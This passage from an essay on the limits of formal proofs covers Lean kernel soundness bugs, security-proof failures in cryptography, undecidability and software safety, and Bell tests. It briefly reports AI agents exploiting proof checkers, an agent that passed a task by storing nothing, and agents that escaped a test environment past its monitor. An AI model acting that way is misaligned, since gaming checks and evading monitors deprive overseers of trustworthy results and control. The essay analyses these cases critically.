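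skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' explanation. The fault concerned data types whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. If the outer type had a parameter that it never used, the rewriting dropped whatever the author had put in that place, and the kernel never checked it. By putting a nonsensical expression there, one could prove a contradiction and hence anything, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

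Nanoda did check that place, but an unrelated fault made it accept the expression in Kumar's proof. Someone else had reported that fault, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the fault in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because it copies the kernel's handling of these types.

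On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, the formal name for a contradiction, removing everything about the Collatz conjecture and leaving only the fault. The developers wrote a repair within an hour of the report, and Lean's release notes of 28 July (2026) advise people who check potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda too. The fault was in the program, not in Lean's logic. Ordinary definitions could not trigger it; it took code that sent a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the error.

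It was one of several soundness bugs in Lean. Lean's notes of 22 July 2026 describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes of 10 August list this bug, Kumar's and three more, and those of 21 August add another three, as well as faults in a library for large numbers. Lean's developers therefore had at least eight soundness bugs to repair in about a month. The table gives the four for which the notes report how nanoda performed.

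| Fault in Lean | Repaired | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (Collatz) | 28 July | An older version accepted the false proof |
| Wrong test for whether something is a proposition | 21 August | Accepted the false proof |
| Faulty record of earlier comparisons | 21 August | Rejected the false proofs |
| Overflow of a 32-bit counter | 21 August | Not affected |

The faulty record of comparisons is a small example of applying a theorem where its premises fail. To save time, the kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal, and if it had found a = b and b = c, it concluded that a = c. That inference is valid for equality, but the kernel's test for equality is deliberately incomplete and sometimes returns "no" for equal expressions. The test could therefore return "yes" for a and b and for b and c, but "no" for a and c. As a result, the kernel's answer depended on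 the order in which it compared the expressions. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the fault, using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then used it to build two false proofs.

Nanoda shared the faulty test for propositions, but the developers believe that lean4lean does not have it. Lean4lean had the Collatz fault, which a current nanoda would have caught. Either checker alone would therefore have missed a fault that the other could detect. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on the blog Machine Logic, Paulson writes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

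### Fermat's Last Theorem on one screen

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published what looked like a similar case. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic had announced a formal proof with 13 million lines of Lean, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented one that fits in a screenshot.

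This case involved a mismatch between two versions of a function, not a fault in the kernel. Many of Lean's functions have both a logical definition and compiled code that runs fast. One such function cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece at an extremely high position, the definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. A command called native_decide lets a proof use the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits used the definition to prove that the piece was empty and the compiled code to prove that it was not, then derived Fermat's theorem from the contradiction.

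A proof that uses native_decide assumes, as an axiom, that the compiled code gave the right answer. In this case the axiom was false. The kernel correctly derived the conclusion from its premises, but those premises included this bridging assumption about the compiler. Anyone who asks Lean to list the theorem's axioms will find this one, whereas the list would not reveal a soundness bug in the kernel. Lean's developers merged a fix for the unsafe memory access about three hours after the report, but took five days to make the code agree with the definition.

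### A verified protocol that leaked its secret

*Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) examines an implementation of a *zero-knowledge protocol* that people might have used in good faith. Such a protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true, for example that she knows a password, without revealing the secret information behind it. The implementation came with proofs, machine-checked in the proof assistant EasyCrypt, that a cheating prover cannot convince an honest verifier of a falsehood and that the verifier learns nothing about the secret.

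The proof about cheating provers was done incorrectly, so an attacker could make honest verifiers accept false statements. The formal model of what it means to reveal nothing was also deficient, so a verifier could recover the secret. Oechsner and colleagues found another gap in the earlier pen-and-paper proof on which the EasyCrypt proof was based. Depending on how one reads the protocol, this gap might also let a malicious verifier learn the secret. They blame the developers' model and proof, not EasyCrypt's checker. Pereira, who contributed to the critique, had also helped create the implementation.

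### Which part is usually at fault?

People find specification errors whenever they look for them. The defects in about one specification in ten in the two earlier collections, the 80 faulty entries in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* and the cases in *Re:Form* all come from ordinary attempts to write correct specifications. False assumptions about unproved code are at least as common in complete systems, and they account for most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in three distributed systems.

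None of the wrong programs in these cases passed verification because of a kernel fault. The closest case is the IronFleet build program that ignored a crashed prover, but that fault was in the surrounding tools. Eight kernel faults in a month is a lot, but people and AI models found them by looking for ways to cheat, and several can be exploited only by a program written for that purpose.

These counts don't give comparable rates, because one would be errors per specification and the other errors per kernel. A kernel fault could also matter far more, because it might affect every theorem the kernel has accepted. But it is easy to recover from, because once the developers have repaired the kernel, anyone can rerun the old proofs, and a proof written in good faith will almost always pass. Correcting a specification requires somebody to realise what they had meant, and often requires a new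 program and a new proof.

Whether the risk from kernel bugs stays low depends on who writes the proofs. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true has no reason to exploit a soundness bug and is unlikely to hit one by accident. An AI agent that has to get a proof accepted may find it easier to exploit the checker than to prove the theorem. The agent with the key-value store took a similar shortcut when it stored nothing. Before checking the models' answers, Bursuc and colleagues screened them for tricks such as using "sorry", a word that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

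## Why are systems with security proofs still broken?

AI agents that exploit a proof checker are a new kind of opponent, but cryptographers have always had to plan for opponents. Since the 1970s they have tried to prove that their systems would withstand attacks. People have still broken some of these systems, usually without finding a mistake in the proof.

### What Rabin proved

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme based on squaring. The owner of a key picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. To encrypt a number x, the sender squares it and takes the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows the primes can easily recover x. Rabin proved that anyone who can recover x without knowing the primes can also find them.

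The proof is easy to follow with n = 77. Suppose a machine can decrypt without knowing the factors of 77. We choose a number, say 9, and give the machine only the remainder when its square is divided by 77, which is 4. Four numbers below 77 have squares with this remainder: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The machine's answer cannot depend on which of them we chose. Suppose it returns 2. Then 9² − 2² = (9 − 2)(9 + 2) is a multiple of 77, but neither bracket is, so each shares a factor with 77. The first gives us 7. The answer 75 would also have given us a factor, but 9 or 68 would not, and we would have tried again with another number. Each attempt succeeds about half the time, however large n is.

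An argument of this form, called a *security reduction*, shows that if an attacker with certain powers can break a scheme, then some mathematical problem, in this case factoring, can be solved efficiently. This does not prove that the scheme is secure, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, makes this point in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. To conclude that a real system is secure, we need three bridging assumptions: that the problem is hard at the sizes in use, that real attackers have no powers beyond those in the proof, and that the device does what the scheme prescribes.

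### What the attacker can do

Rabin's proof also shows how to break his scheme. The proof factors n with the help of a hypothetical machine that can decrypt, but the owner of the key can decrypt too. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, soon pointed out that an attacker could trick the owner into decrypting texts of the attacker's choosing and use the answers to factor n. Cryptographers call this a *chosen-ciphertext attack*. The theorem remains true, but it is about attackers who never get such answers.

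In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a stranger can use a server's error messages to read encrypted messages. He attacked an early version of RSA encryption by observing how a server responded to messages it could not process. Each response revealed a little about the decrypted text, and he could combine the responses to recover it. That version of RSA had no proof like Rabin's, so the attack did not expose a gap in a theorem, but it did show that Rivest's worry was realistic. MIRI adds that security proofs usually leave out side channels such as a computer's power consumption, much as seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out timing.

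### Two proofs about Wi-Fi

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. The phone then encrypts each packet of data using the key and a packet number, or *nonce*, that goes up by one each time. The key and the nonce determine a string of bits k, and the phone sends the packet m as

c = m ⊕ k,

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of m for which the matching bit of k is 1. If two packets use the same k, then c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂, because k cancels out. Anyone who knows one of the packets can then read the other, so a nonce must never occur twice with the same key.

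Vanhoef (2017) recalls in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that Wi-Fi's four-message handshake had withstood every attack except password guessing for more than a decade. Researchers had proved that the key it negotiates is secret, and had separately proved the encryption protocol secure. Messages can get lost, so the access point repeats the third message if it receives no reply. A phone that received the message twice installed the same key twice, and each time it reset the nonce to its initial value. An attacker within range could trigger the reset and then decrypt packets.

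*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post from the day of the announcement, asks how the flaw survived a formal proof.

Both theorems were true, but neither covered what went wrong. KRACK Attacks, the website about the flaw, states that the attacks recover neither the password nor the key, so the key stayed secret, as researchers had proved. The encryption is secure as long as nonces do not repeat. But nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption are secure together, and the proof about the handshake did not cover how often a phone installs the key.

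The flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard, so devices that followed the standard correctly had it too. The standard also suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it, which led Linux and newer Android devices to reinstall an all-zero key. Erbsen and colleagues proved a single theorem about their whole light-bulb system to rule out mismatches like this one between separately proved parts.

### Detectors that stopped detecting photons

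Quantum key distribution relies on quantum mechanics to reveal eavesdroppers, so its security does not depend on any problem being hard to solve. The sender encodes the bits of a key in single photons, and an eavesdropper who measures the photons disturbs some of them. The users compare a sample of their results, and too many errors reveal the eavesdropper.

Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, point out that every proof of this kind makes assumptions about the devices. They tested the detectors in two commercial systems and found that bright light turned them into ordinary light meters, which no longer responded to single photons. An eavesdropper who controlled the light could choose what the detectors registered and obtain the entire key without causing suspicious errors. This was possible within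 the laws of physics because the real detectors behaved differently from the one in the proof.

Lydersen and colleagues showed that they could control the detectors but did not build a complete eavesdropping device for the commercial systems, because they thought it would not expose the problem further. Such a device had already worked on a 290-metre experimental link. Not every imperfect device leads to total failure. In an earlier attack on a modified commercial system, the eavesdropper obtained partial information about the key in only 4 per cent of attempts.

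### Noise with missing values

A mismatch too small for most people to notice can also defeat a proof. *Differential privacy* is a guarantee for people whose data contribute to published statistics. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data. A randomised answer f is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S].

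If ε is small, the answer reveals very little about whether any particular person is in the database. To publish a count, one can add random noise whose probability density at x is proportional to exp(−ε|x|). One person changes the count by at most 1, say from c to c′. The densities of a published answer y in the two cases then have the ratio

exp(ε(|y − c′| − |y − c|)) ≤ exp(ε),

because |y − c′| and |y − c| differ by at most 1.

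This proof is about real numbers, but computers usually store fractions in 64 bits. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that the usual way of generating the noise never produces some of the numbers a computer can store, so which answers are possible depends on the true count. In one example, the true count is 0 or 1 and ε is 1/3. The answer 1.5 + 2 · 2⁻⁵² is possible only if the count is 1, and 1.5 + 3 · 2⁻⁵² only if it is 0. These answers differ by about 0.0000000000000002, but either one reveals the true count.

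All four publicly available general-purpose systems for differential privacy were vulnerable. Their designers had taken care to block side channels such as timing, but the published answers, which were supposed to be safe, revealed the data. In *Are We There Yet?* (2021), Jin, McMurtry and colleagues carried out a similar attack on systems that use Gaussian noise, including systems for training deep learning models.

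This example shows that Fletcher's principle depends on which models count as similar. The computer's noise falls into any ordinary interval with almost exactly the right probability, so by that measure it is very close to the noise in the proof. But the definition of differential privacy covers every set S, including sets that contain only one number. For some of these sets, the probability that the output is in the set is positive with one database and zero with the other, so no value of ε is large enough to satisfy the definition.

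### What failed in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In May 2026 it reached the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the US standards institute, but nobody had deployed it. Its security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The secret key is a matrix B that describes a lattice, and the public key is essentially BᵀB, which records the lengths of B's columns and the angles between them. For example, if B has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the public key has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 2). Recovering a suitable B from such a small public key is easy, but HAWK-512, the smaller version intended for use, has a 1,024-dimensional lattice.

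*HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), the scheme's specification, bases confidence in the design on a reduction and confidence in the key sizes on the study of known attacks. Fehr and Huang prove a reduction of this kind in *On the Quantum Security of HAWK*. They show that anyone who can forge signatures can solve the *one-more shortest vector problem*, where the task is to take some short vectors of the lattice and produce another that is not a trivial variant of them.

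The original conjecture that this problem is hard had already failed in 2024, when researchers found an easy way to turn one short vector into another, which solved the problem. The designers responded by counting the new vector as a trivial variant. They also state in the specification that the revised problem can be solved efficiently at HAWK's actual key sizes, so the reduction gave no assurance about those sizes. Van Gent and Pulles write in their 2025 paper *HAWK* that larger keys would have led to a presumably hard version of the problem but made the scheme less compact.

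Van Gent and Pulles also proved that an attacker who knew one more symmetry of the lattice could recover the secret key much faster, roughly halving the bits of security. They took this as evidence that such symmetries are hard to find, but acknowledged that recovering the key might be easier than people assumed. In July 2026, Straznickas and Weis presented a way to find one in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. AI produced most of the mathematics. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The table gives the estimated number of elementary operations needed to recover a key.

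| Estimate | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' estimate from earlier attacks | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2²⁸⁸ |
| New attack, with a proved limit on its number of steps | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2¹⁸² |
| New attack, by the designers' own less formal method | about 2⁸¹ | about 2¹⁴⁷ |

Even by the estimate in the middle row, the attack reduces the work needed to break HAWK-512 by a factor of about four trillion. It is often described as halving HAWK's security, which fits the bottom row better. Straznickas and Weis also took a few hours on one server to recover keys for HAWK-256, a small version the designers had published as a target.

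The attack showed that recovering a key at the chosen sizes takes less computation than the designers had estimated. The reduction is still a valid theorem. The attack also did not refute the theorem's conjecture that no efficient general method exists for recovering keys, because the computation it requires still grows exponentially with the size of the key. One could call the designers' estimate a conjecture too, since nobody had proved it, but the theorem does not assume it.

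This distinction matters because larger keys can compensate for a wrong estimate. They would not have protected SIKE, another candidate for a NIST standard, which researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. HAWK's designers announced on their website, Hawk, on 29 July 2026 that they were withdrawing the scheme, explaining that simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would make it uncompetitive.

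*Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refutes a separate claim in HAWK's specification that the scheme has certain security properties beyond resistance to forgery. The claim failed because the definitions of these properties let attackers register public keys they choose, and HAWK's reference program hardly checks whether a key is valid.

### Why an opponent changes the problem

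Engineers can use records of past storms to judge whether a bridge will withstand the wind, because the wind does not depend on where the bridge is weak. Attackers, however, look for weaknesses, so a condition that would almost never arise by chance may arise as soon as someone knows it is useful. For instance, a random 64-bit number would almost never be large enough to trigger the fault in Lean's runtime, but an attacker can write such a number into a file.

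Attackers also undermine the assumption that errors are independent. Storing three copies of each bit protects memory from cosmic rays, which rarely flip two copies of the same bit, but an attacker who can choose which bits to flip would flip two copies deliberately.

A good record is weaker evidence for the same reason. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but that showed only that the reviewers had not found the attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, just a more thorough use of known tools. It adds that public-key cryptography depends on a handful of problems, and that too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. NIST had identified HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a main challenge, according to a message quoted in *Announcement of the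 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). As AI makes it easier to search for attacks, surviving a few years of human review will count for less, though surviving a thorough search by AI could count for more.

Proofs are also useful because attackers may try something that testers didn't think of. A reduction covers every attack within its model, including those that nobody has invented yet. An attacker then has to solve the problem that the reduction assumes is hard, or use an attack that the model leaves out.

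### The dispute over "provable security"

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised the way cryptographers use such proofs in a series of papers called *Another Look*. They argue that the term "provable security" suggests more certainty than the proofs provide, because a reduction depends on an unproved conjecture and a particular definition of an attack, and the proof itself may be wrong. MIRI gives the example of a signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007. Its four-page security proof contained an error that nobody noticed until Hwang and colleagues showed two years later that the scheme was easy to break.

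Defenders such as the cryptographer Ivan Damgård maintain that reductions are useful despite these limits. One good argument is that if the security of many schemes depends on factoring being hard, researchers can concentrate on factoring instead of studying each scheme from scratch. A precise definition of an attack also lets critics point out what it omits, as Rivest did with Rabin's scheme. And a scheme can be secure even if its proof is faulty. When researchers tried to formalise a proof for the signature scheme Dilithium, they found a gap that also occurred in proofs for related schemes. They repaired the proofs and confirmed that Dilithium's claimed level of security still held.

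Like the dispute over Fetzer's article, this one is mostly about what the theorems are worth, not whether they are true. Koblitz and Menezes seem right that the name is misleading, since a customer who hears that a scheme is provably secure is unlikely to think of chosen ciphertexts or of a reduction that guarantees nothing at the key size actually used. Their criticisms are reasons to state the assumptions and check the proofs, but they do not show that cryptographers would do better without reductions.

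### Widening the model

Cryptographers have responded to many of these failures by proving theorems about stronger attackers and less perfect devices. After the attacks on Rabin's scheme and RSA, it became standard to require that an encryption scheme stay secure even if the attacker can have any ciphertext decrypted except the one under attack.

Such protection can weaken the guarantee in other ways. One common step replaces the random numbers used in encryption with numbers calculated from the message. According to Bernstein (2024), the theorems about this step are *loose*, meaning that they allow the resulting scheme to be considerably easier to break than the original. He proves for two examples that the scheme does become easier to break, by a factor close to the number of times the attacker evaluates the function that calculates those numbers. If breaking the original takes 2¹²⁸ operations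 and an attacker can evaluate the function 2⁶⁰ times, a loss of that size means that breaking the new scheme takes only about 2⁶⁸ operations. Many systems use this step without choosing larger parameters to compensate.

For Wi-Fi, researchers built a formal model that covers both the handshake and the encryption and lets attackers exploit repeated nonces. The attacks appear in this model when there are no countermeasures, and the researchers proved that the keys remain secret when certain countermeasures are added. This was worth doing because KRACK Attacks reports that follow-up work in 2018 had already found a way round the official defence. Mironov similarly proposed a new way of adding noise and proved that it preserves privacy under mild assumptions about floating-point arithmetic.

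Lydersen and colleagues wanted the same for quantum key distribution. They suggested measuring the light that enters the receiver, but insisted that the security proof should include the meter. *Device-independent* protocols go further and require no model of how the detectors work. In each round, two users choose one of two settings at random, and their devices answer +1 or −1. Let a and a′ be the first device's answers for its two settings, and b and b′ the second's. If the answers for all settings are fixed in advance, then

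ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

is always 2 or −2, because one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The average over many rounds therefore cannot exceed 2, whereas devices that share entangled particles can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. A score well above 2 shows that the devices are not just repeating answers that an eavesdropper prepared, whatever is inside them.

The users have to count the rounds in which a detector fails to respond, or an eavesdropper could fake a high score by suppressing the unfavourable ones. They also have to assume that the devices cannot learn the settings in advance and do not transmit the key. A radio transmitter hidden in one of the devices would send the key to an eavesdropper without changing the score of 2.83.

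## Do impossibility theorems bind real systems?

The bound of 2 is a negative theorem because it rules out higher scores for devices that only repeat prepared answers. Negative theorems depend on premises just as positive ones do, although they can seem firmer because no engineer can do what is mathematically impossible. If a real system violates one of the premises, the bound may not hold for it. For example, two devices that secretly exchanged their settings by radio could score 4, the highest possible score. Someone who forgets the premises may give up on something possible, while someone who notices that a premise is false may wrongly assume that the difficulty has gone away.

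### The halting theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually halts on that input.

If such a program, H, existed, we could write a program G that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. If H outputs yes, G loops forever, and if H outputs no, G stops. When G is given its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

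Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every property of a program's results. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether its output is always the square of its input. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which hold of every computable function or of none.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but people can still prove that particular programs halt. A method that fails for some programs may work for many others. For example, a program might start with two positive whole numbers, x and y. In each round it either subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y, or just subtracts 1 from y, and it stops when either number reaches 0. Either step lowers 2x + y by exactly 1. Since 2x + y can never be negative, the program halts after at most 2x + y rounds, where x and y are the starting values.

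A tool that looks for proofs that programs halt does not contradict Turing's theorem as long as it can fail to answer for some programs. In a 2011 editorial in Communications of the ACM, Moshe Vardi described one such tool, Terminator, which could handle many real programs and had found subtle errors in Microsoft's software. He attributed its success to the fact that programmers almost never think of deep reasons for a program to stop, so most programs that halt do so for simple reasons.

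### One kilobyte of memory

Both theorems are about machines with unlimited memory. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* quotes a 1947 lecture in which Turing said it had been essential to his arguments "that the memory should be infinite".

A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it receives no input while running, each state determines the next, so the machine either halts within 2ⁿ steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats the same cycle forever. We can find out which by running it and counting the steps. A program that does this, the checker, needs memory for its counter as well as for a copy of the machine. Turing's argument does not rule out the checker, because a program G that contained it would not fit into n bits, so the checker would never have to answer a question about G.

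This works well for a machine with 16 bits, which has 65,536 states. But a kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. At a billion billion steps a second, going through them all would take about 10²⁴⁴⁸ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The halting theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they are finite, but that is almost no help in practice.

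Turing's argument also limits how quickly a program can be checked. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* adapts it to the question of whether a program halts within n steps. Suppose a checker could always answer in slightly fewer than n steps. A program could then run the checker on itself and still have time to do the opposite, stopping at once if the answer is no and running past n steps if it is yes, making the checker wrong. So no general method is always faster than running the program, leaving aside the cost of simulating one machine on another.

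This result fits real computers better than Turing's, but it still concerns methods that must work for every program. The article also describes a ten-line program designed to crash if given an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Proving that it never crashes, however large the number, would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 270 years when the article was written. If the program uses 32-bit integers, we know it never crashes, because people have checked all the even numbers in that range.

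### From undecidability to deployed software

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, apply the halting theorem to software security. They call a program P safe if

for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps causes no violation.

One successful attack shows that P is unsafe, and anyone can check the attack by running it. Showing that P is safe requires covering every input and every number of steps.

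Kang and Kim prove that no program can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. If a program known to be unsafe starts only after some other, harmless program has halted, the combination is unsafe exactly when the harmless one halts. A general test for safety would therefore also be a general test for halting.

They then show that a better source of attacks, such as an AI model, does not help. Suppose a tool tries a limited number of attacks on each program and declares the program safe if they all fail. However good the attacks are, the tool will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs. If it wrongly cleared only finitely many, we could list those in a table and check the table before running the tool. That would give us a perfect test, which cannot exist.

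Kang and Kim concede that, strictly speaking, these theorems do not apply to a deployed system, because a real machine has at most 2ⁿ states. But no defender can check that many, so they argue that the states are "practically no different from infinitely many", and they treat them as infinite when considering the safety of a real system.

Their practical conclusion is right, but undecidability does not support it. Passing some tests does not establish a claim about all inputs unless the tests cover all of them. The adding program gave 65,535 correct totals in a row before failing, and explaining the failure did not require any theorem of Turing's. Undecidability adds that the tool wrongly clears infinitely many programs, but this does not hold for real machines, because only finitely many programs fit into a given memory. A complete table of the tool's mistakes could therefore exist. The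 theorem does not rule out that the tool is right about every program anyone will ever run.

The number of states also does not show that every method of checking is hopeless. Kang and Kim emphasise that undecidability does not prevent people from proving a particular program safe, and that such a proof need not go through the states one by one. They add that some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given theory. But this, too, depends on unlimited memory. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the example of a program that derives theorems from the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem one cannot prove this from the axioms. On a real computer, the program would run out of memory after finitely many steps. One could in principle prove everything it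 does until then by writing out each step, though the proof might be far too long to write down.

Engineers can also avoid judging arbitrary programs. No general method can determine whether any given program will halt, but a timer that cuts every program off after an hour ensures that they all stop. Kang and Kim object that a monitor blocks only what passes through it, so someone has to show that nothing can bypass it. That is true, but they have to show this only for one particular monitor, and engineers can design that monitor to make the proof easy.

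The more useful part of their paper describes four places where risk remains after someone has proved a program safe. The table lists them, with examples of what can go wrong in each.

| What has to be right | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a false theorem, as Lean did with the Collatz disproof |
| The theory used in the proof is consistent | Every statement has a proof, including false ones |
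| The definitions express what people mean by safety | An unsafe program meets its specification |
| The model covers everything the deployed system can do | The system does something that the proof never considered |

For claims of this kind, the theory only needs to be consistent, even though a consistent theory can prove falsehoods of other kinds. If the theory proved P safe although some input caused a violation, it could also prove that the violation occurs, by following the run step by step, and would contradict itself. Consistency is a fairly comfortable assumption, because all proofs in the theory share it and logicians have studied it for a long time.

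The last row of the table is a bridging assumption, which Kang and Kim think needs checking for each deployed system. In the July 2026 security incident they discuss, AI agents escaped a test environment by a route its monitor did not cover. None of these four risks depends on undecidability, so they apply to finite machines without any argument that those machines are practically infinite.

### Von Neumann's proof

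Physicists also mistook the limits of a theorem for limits of nature. Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that hidden variables determine each result, just as the exact force and direction of a toss determine how a coin lands. In 1932 John von Neumann published what many took to be a proof that this is impossible. According to Del Santo (2026), in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate*, the mathematician Edmund Whittaker cited it in a 1943 lecture and declared hidden determinism "definitely disproved".

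One of von Neumann's premises was that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even for quantities that nobody can measure together. This is true in quantum mechanics, but von Neumann also required it of the hypothetical hidden states, in which every quantity has a definite value that is also its average.

For example, measuring a particle's spin along either of two perpendicular directions gives 1 or −1 in suitable units. Measuring the sum of the two spins requires a magnet at a third angle and gives √2 or −√2. If a hidden state gave both spins definite values, and those values had to add up to the measured sum, the result would be −2, 0 or 2. It never is, so no hidden state satisfies the premise, and the proof is valid.

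Bell (1966) objected in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* that there is no reason to impose this premise on hidden states, which only have to give the right results when averaged. If we prepare many particles with their spin along x, measuring x always gives 1, and measuring y gives 1 or −1 equally often, so the averages are 1 and 0. Measuring the sum gives 1.41 in about 85 per cent of cases and −1.41 in the rest, which averages 1. The averages add up although the individual results never do. Bell also constructed a simple hidden-variable model for a single spin that reproduces all the quantum averages. The philosopher Grete Hermann had made the same objection in 1935, but almost nobody noticed. In 1952 David Bohm had published a complete deterministic theory of a kind many people thought impossible.

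Whittaker's own argument failed in a similar way. When polarised light meets a polarising filter at an angle φ, the fraction of photons that pass is cos²φ. Whittaker supposed that each photon carries a hidden instruction to pass or not. Turning the filter while the photons are in flight changes the fraction that pass but not the instructions, so he concluded that hidden variables cannot explain the change.

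Erwin Schrödinger drafted a reply, which Del Santo has now published. He gave each photon a number between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and let it pass if its number was at least sin²φ. At 30 degrees the threshold is 0.25 and three quarters of the photons pass. At 60 degrees it is 0.75 and a quarter pass. Both fractions match quantum mechanics. Another rule resets the numbers after each filter, so that the next filter also passes the right fraction. Schrödinger did not believe in determinism and only wanted to show that nobody had excluded it. The mathematician Henry Piaggio had written in *Nature* in 1944 that such proofs show at best "that the impossibility holds for the problem as formulated".

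Historians and physicists still disagree about whether von Neumann made a mistake. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that von Neumann excluded only hidden variables that fit the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics, and notes that he called it an exaggeration to declare causality finished. On this reading, the rule about averages defines the sum of two such quantities, so it cannot be false. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that von Neumann's other assumptions already define the sum, so the rule is a substantive claim that he failed to question. They seem to be right, since one can drop the rule for hidden states without changing any prediction of quantum mechanics. But von Neumann's caveats suggest that he was more careful than Whittaker. Neither side thinks the theorem rules out Bohm's theory.

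### Bell's theorem in the laboratory

In 1964 Bell had proved a different impossibility theorem, whose premises are much easier to compare with an experiment. It assumes that the results of measurements on two separated particles depend on properties the particles already have, that no influence travels faster than light, and that the choice of settings is independent of those properties. Under these assumptions, the score S from the previous section cannot exceed 2. For entangled particles and the best settings, quantum theory predicts that each of the four averages in S has a size of about 0.71 and the sign that increases S, so S is about 2.83, the most that quantum theory allows.

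A score reliably above 2 would show that at least one of the premises is false, if the experiment meets the theorem's conditions. Before 2015, no experiment met all of them. In some, the particles were far apart but the detectors missed many of them. In others, the detectors were good enough, but a signal could have passed between the two sides in time to affect the results.

Missed particles matter because they can hide an ordinary explanation. Suppose that in half the rounds the first device responds only to setting a, and the prepared answers for a, b and b′ are all 1. In the other half it responds only to a′, and the prepared answers are 1 for a′ and b and −1 for b′. Counting only the rounds with two answers gives S = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Earlier experimenters therefore had to assume that the particles they detected were a fair sample.

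Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, avoided this assumption in an experiment at Delft. They used one electron in each of two diamonds, in laboratories 1,280 metres apart. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the two photons travelled to a third laboratory roughly halfway between. A trial counted only when detectors there registered the photons in a particular pattern, which showed that the electrons had become entangled with each other. The randomly chosen measurement settings could not influence which trials counted, and every trial that counted produced a result for both electrons. Losing photons therefore slowed the experiment but could not bias the sample.

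The experiment closed the other gap by placing the two sides 1,280 metres apart, a distance light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover. Each side took at most 0.48 microseconds to choose a random setting and prepare the measurement, and 3.7 microseconds to read out the electron, so it finished before a signal could arrive with the other side's setting.

Only about one attempt in 160 million entangled the electrons, so Hensen and colleagues needed 220 hours in Delft to collect 245 trials. They found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. In 196 of the 245 trials, or 80 per cent, the product of the two measurement outcomes had the sign that raises S. The bound of 2 corresponds to 75 per cent of trials, and the quantum maximum to about 85 per cent.

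If the premises of Bell's theorem were true, the probability of a violation at least this large would have been at most 3.9 per cent, even if the devices could remember all previous trials. That is not overwhelming evidence by itself, but two other groups observed violations with photons less than three months later. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) reports these observations and a second run in Delft.

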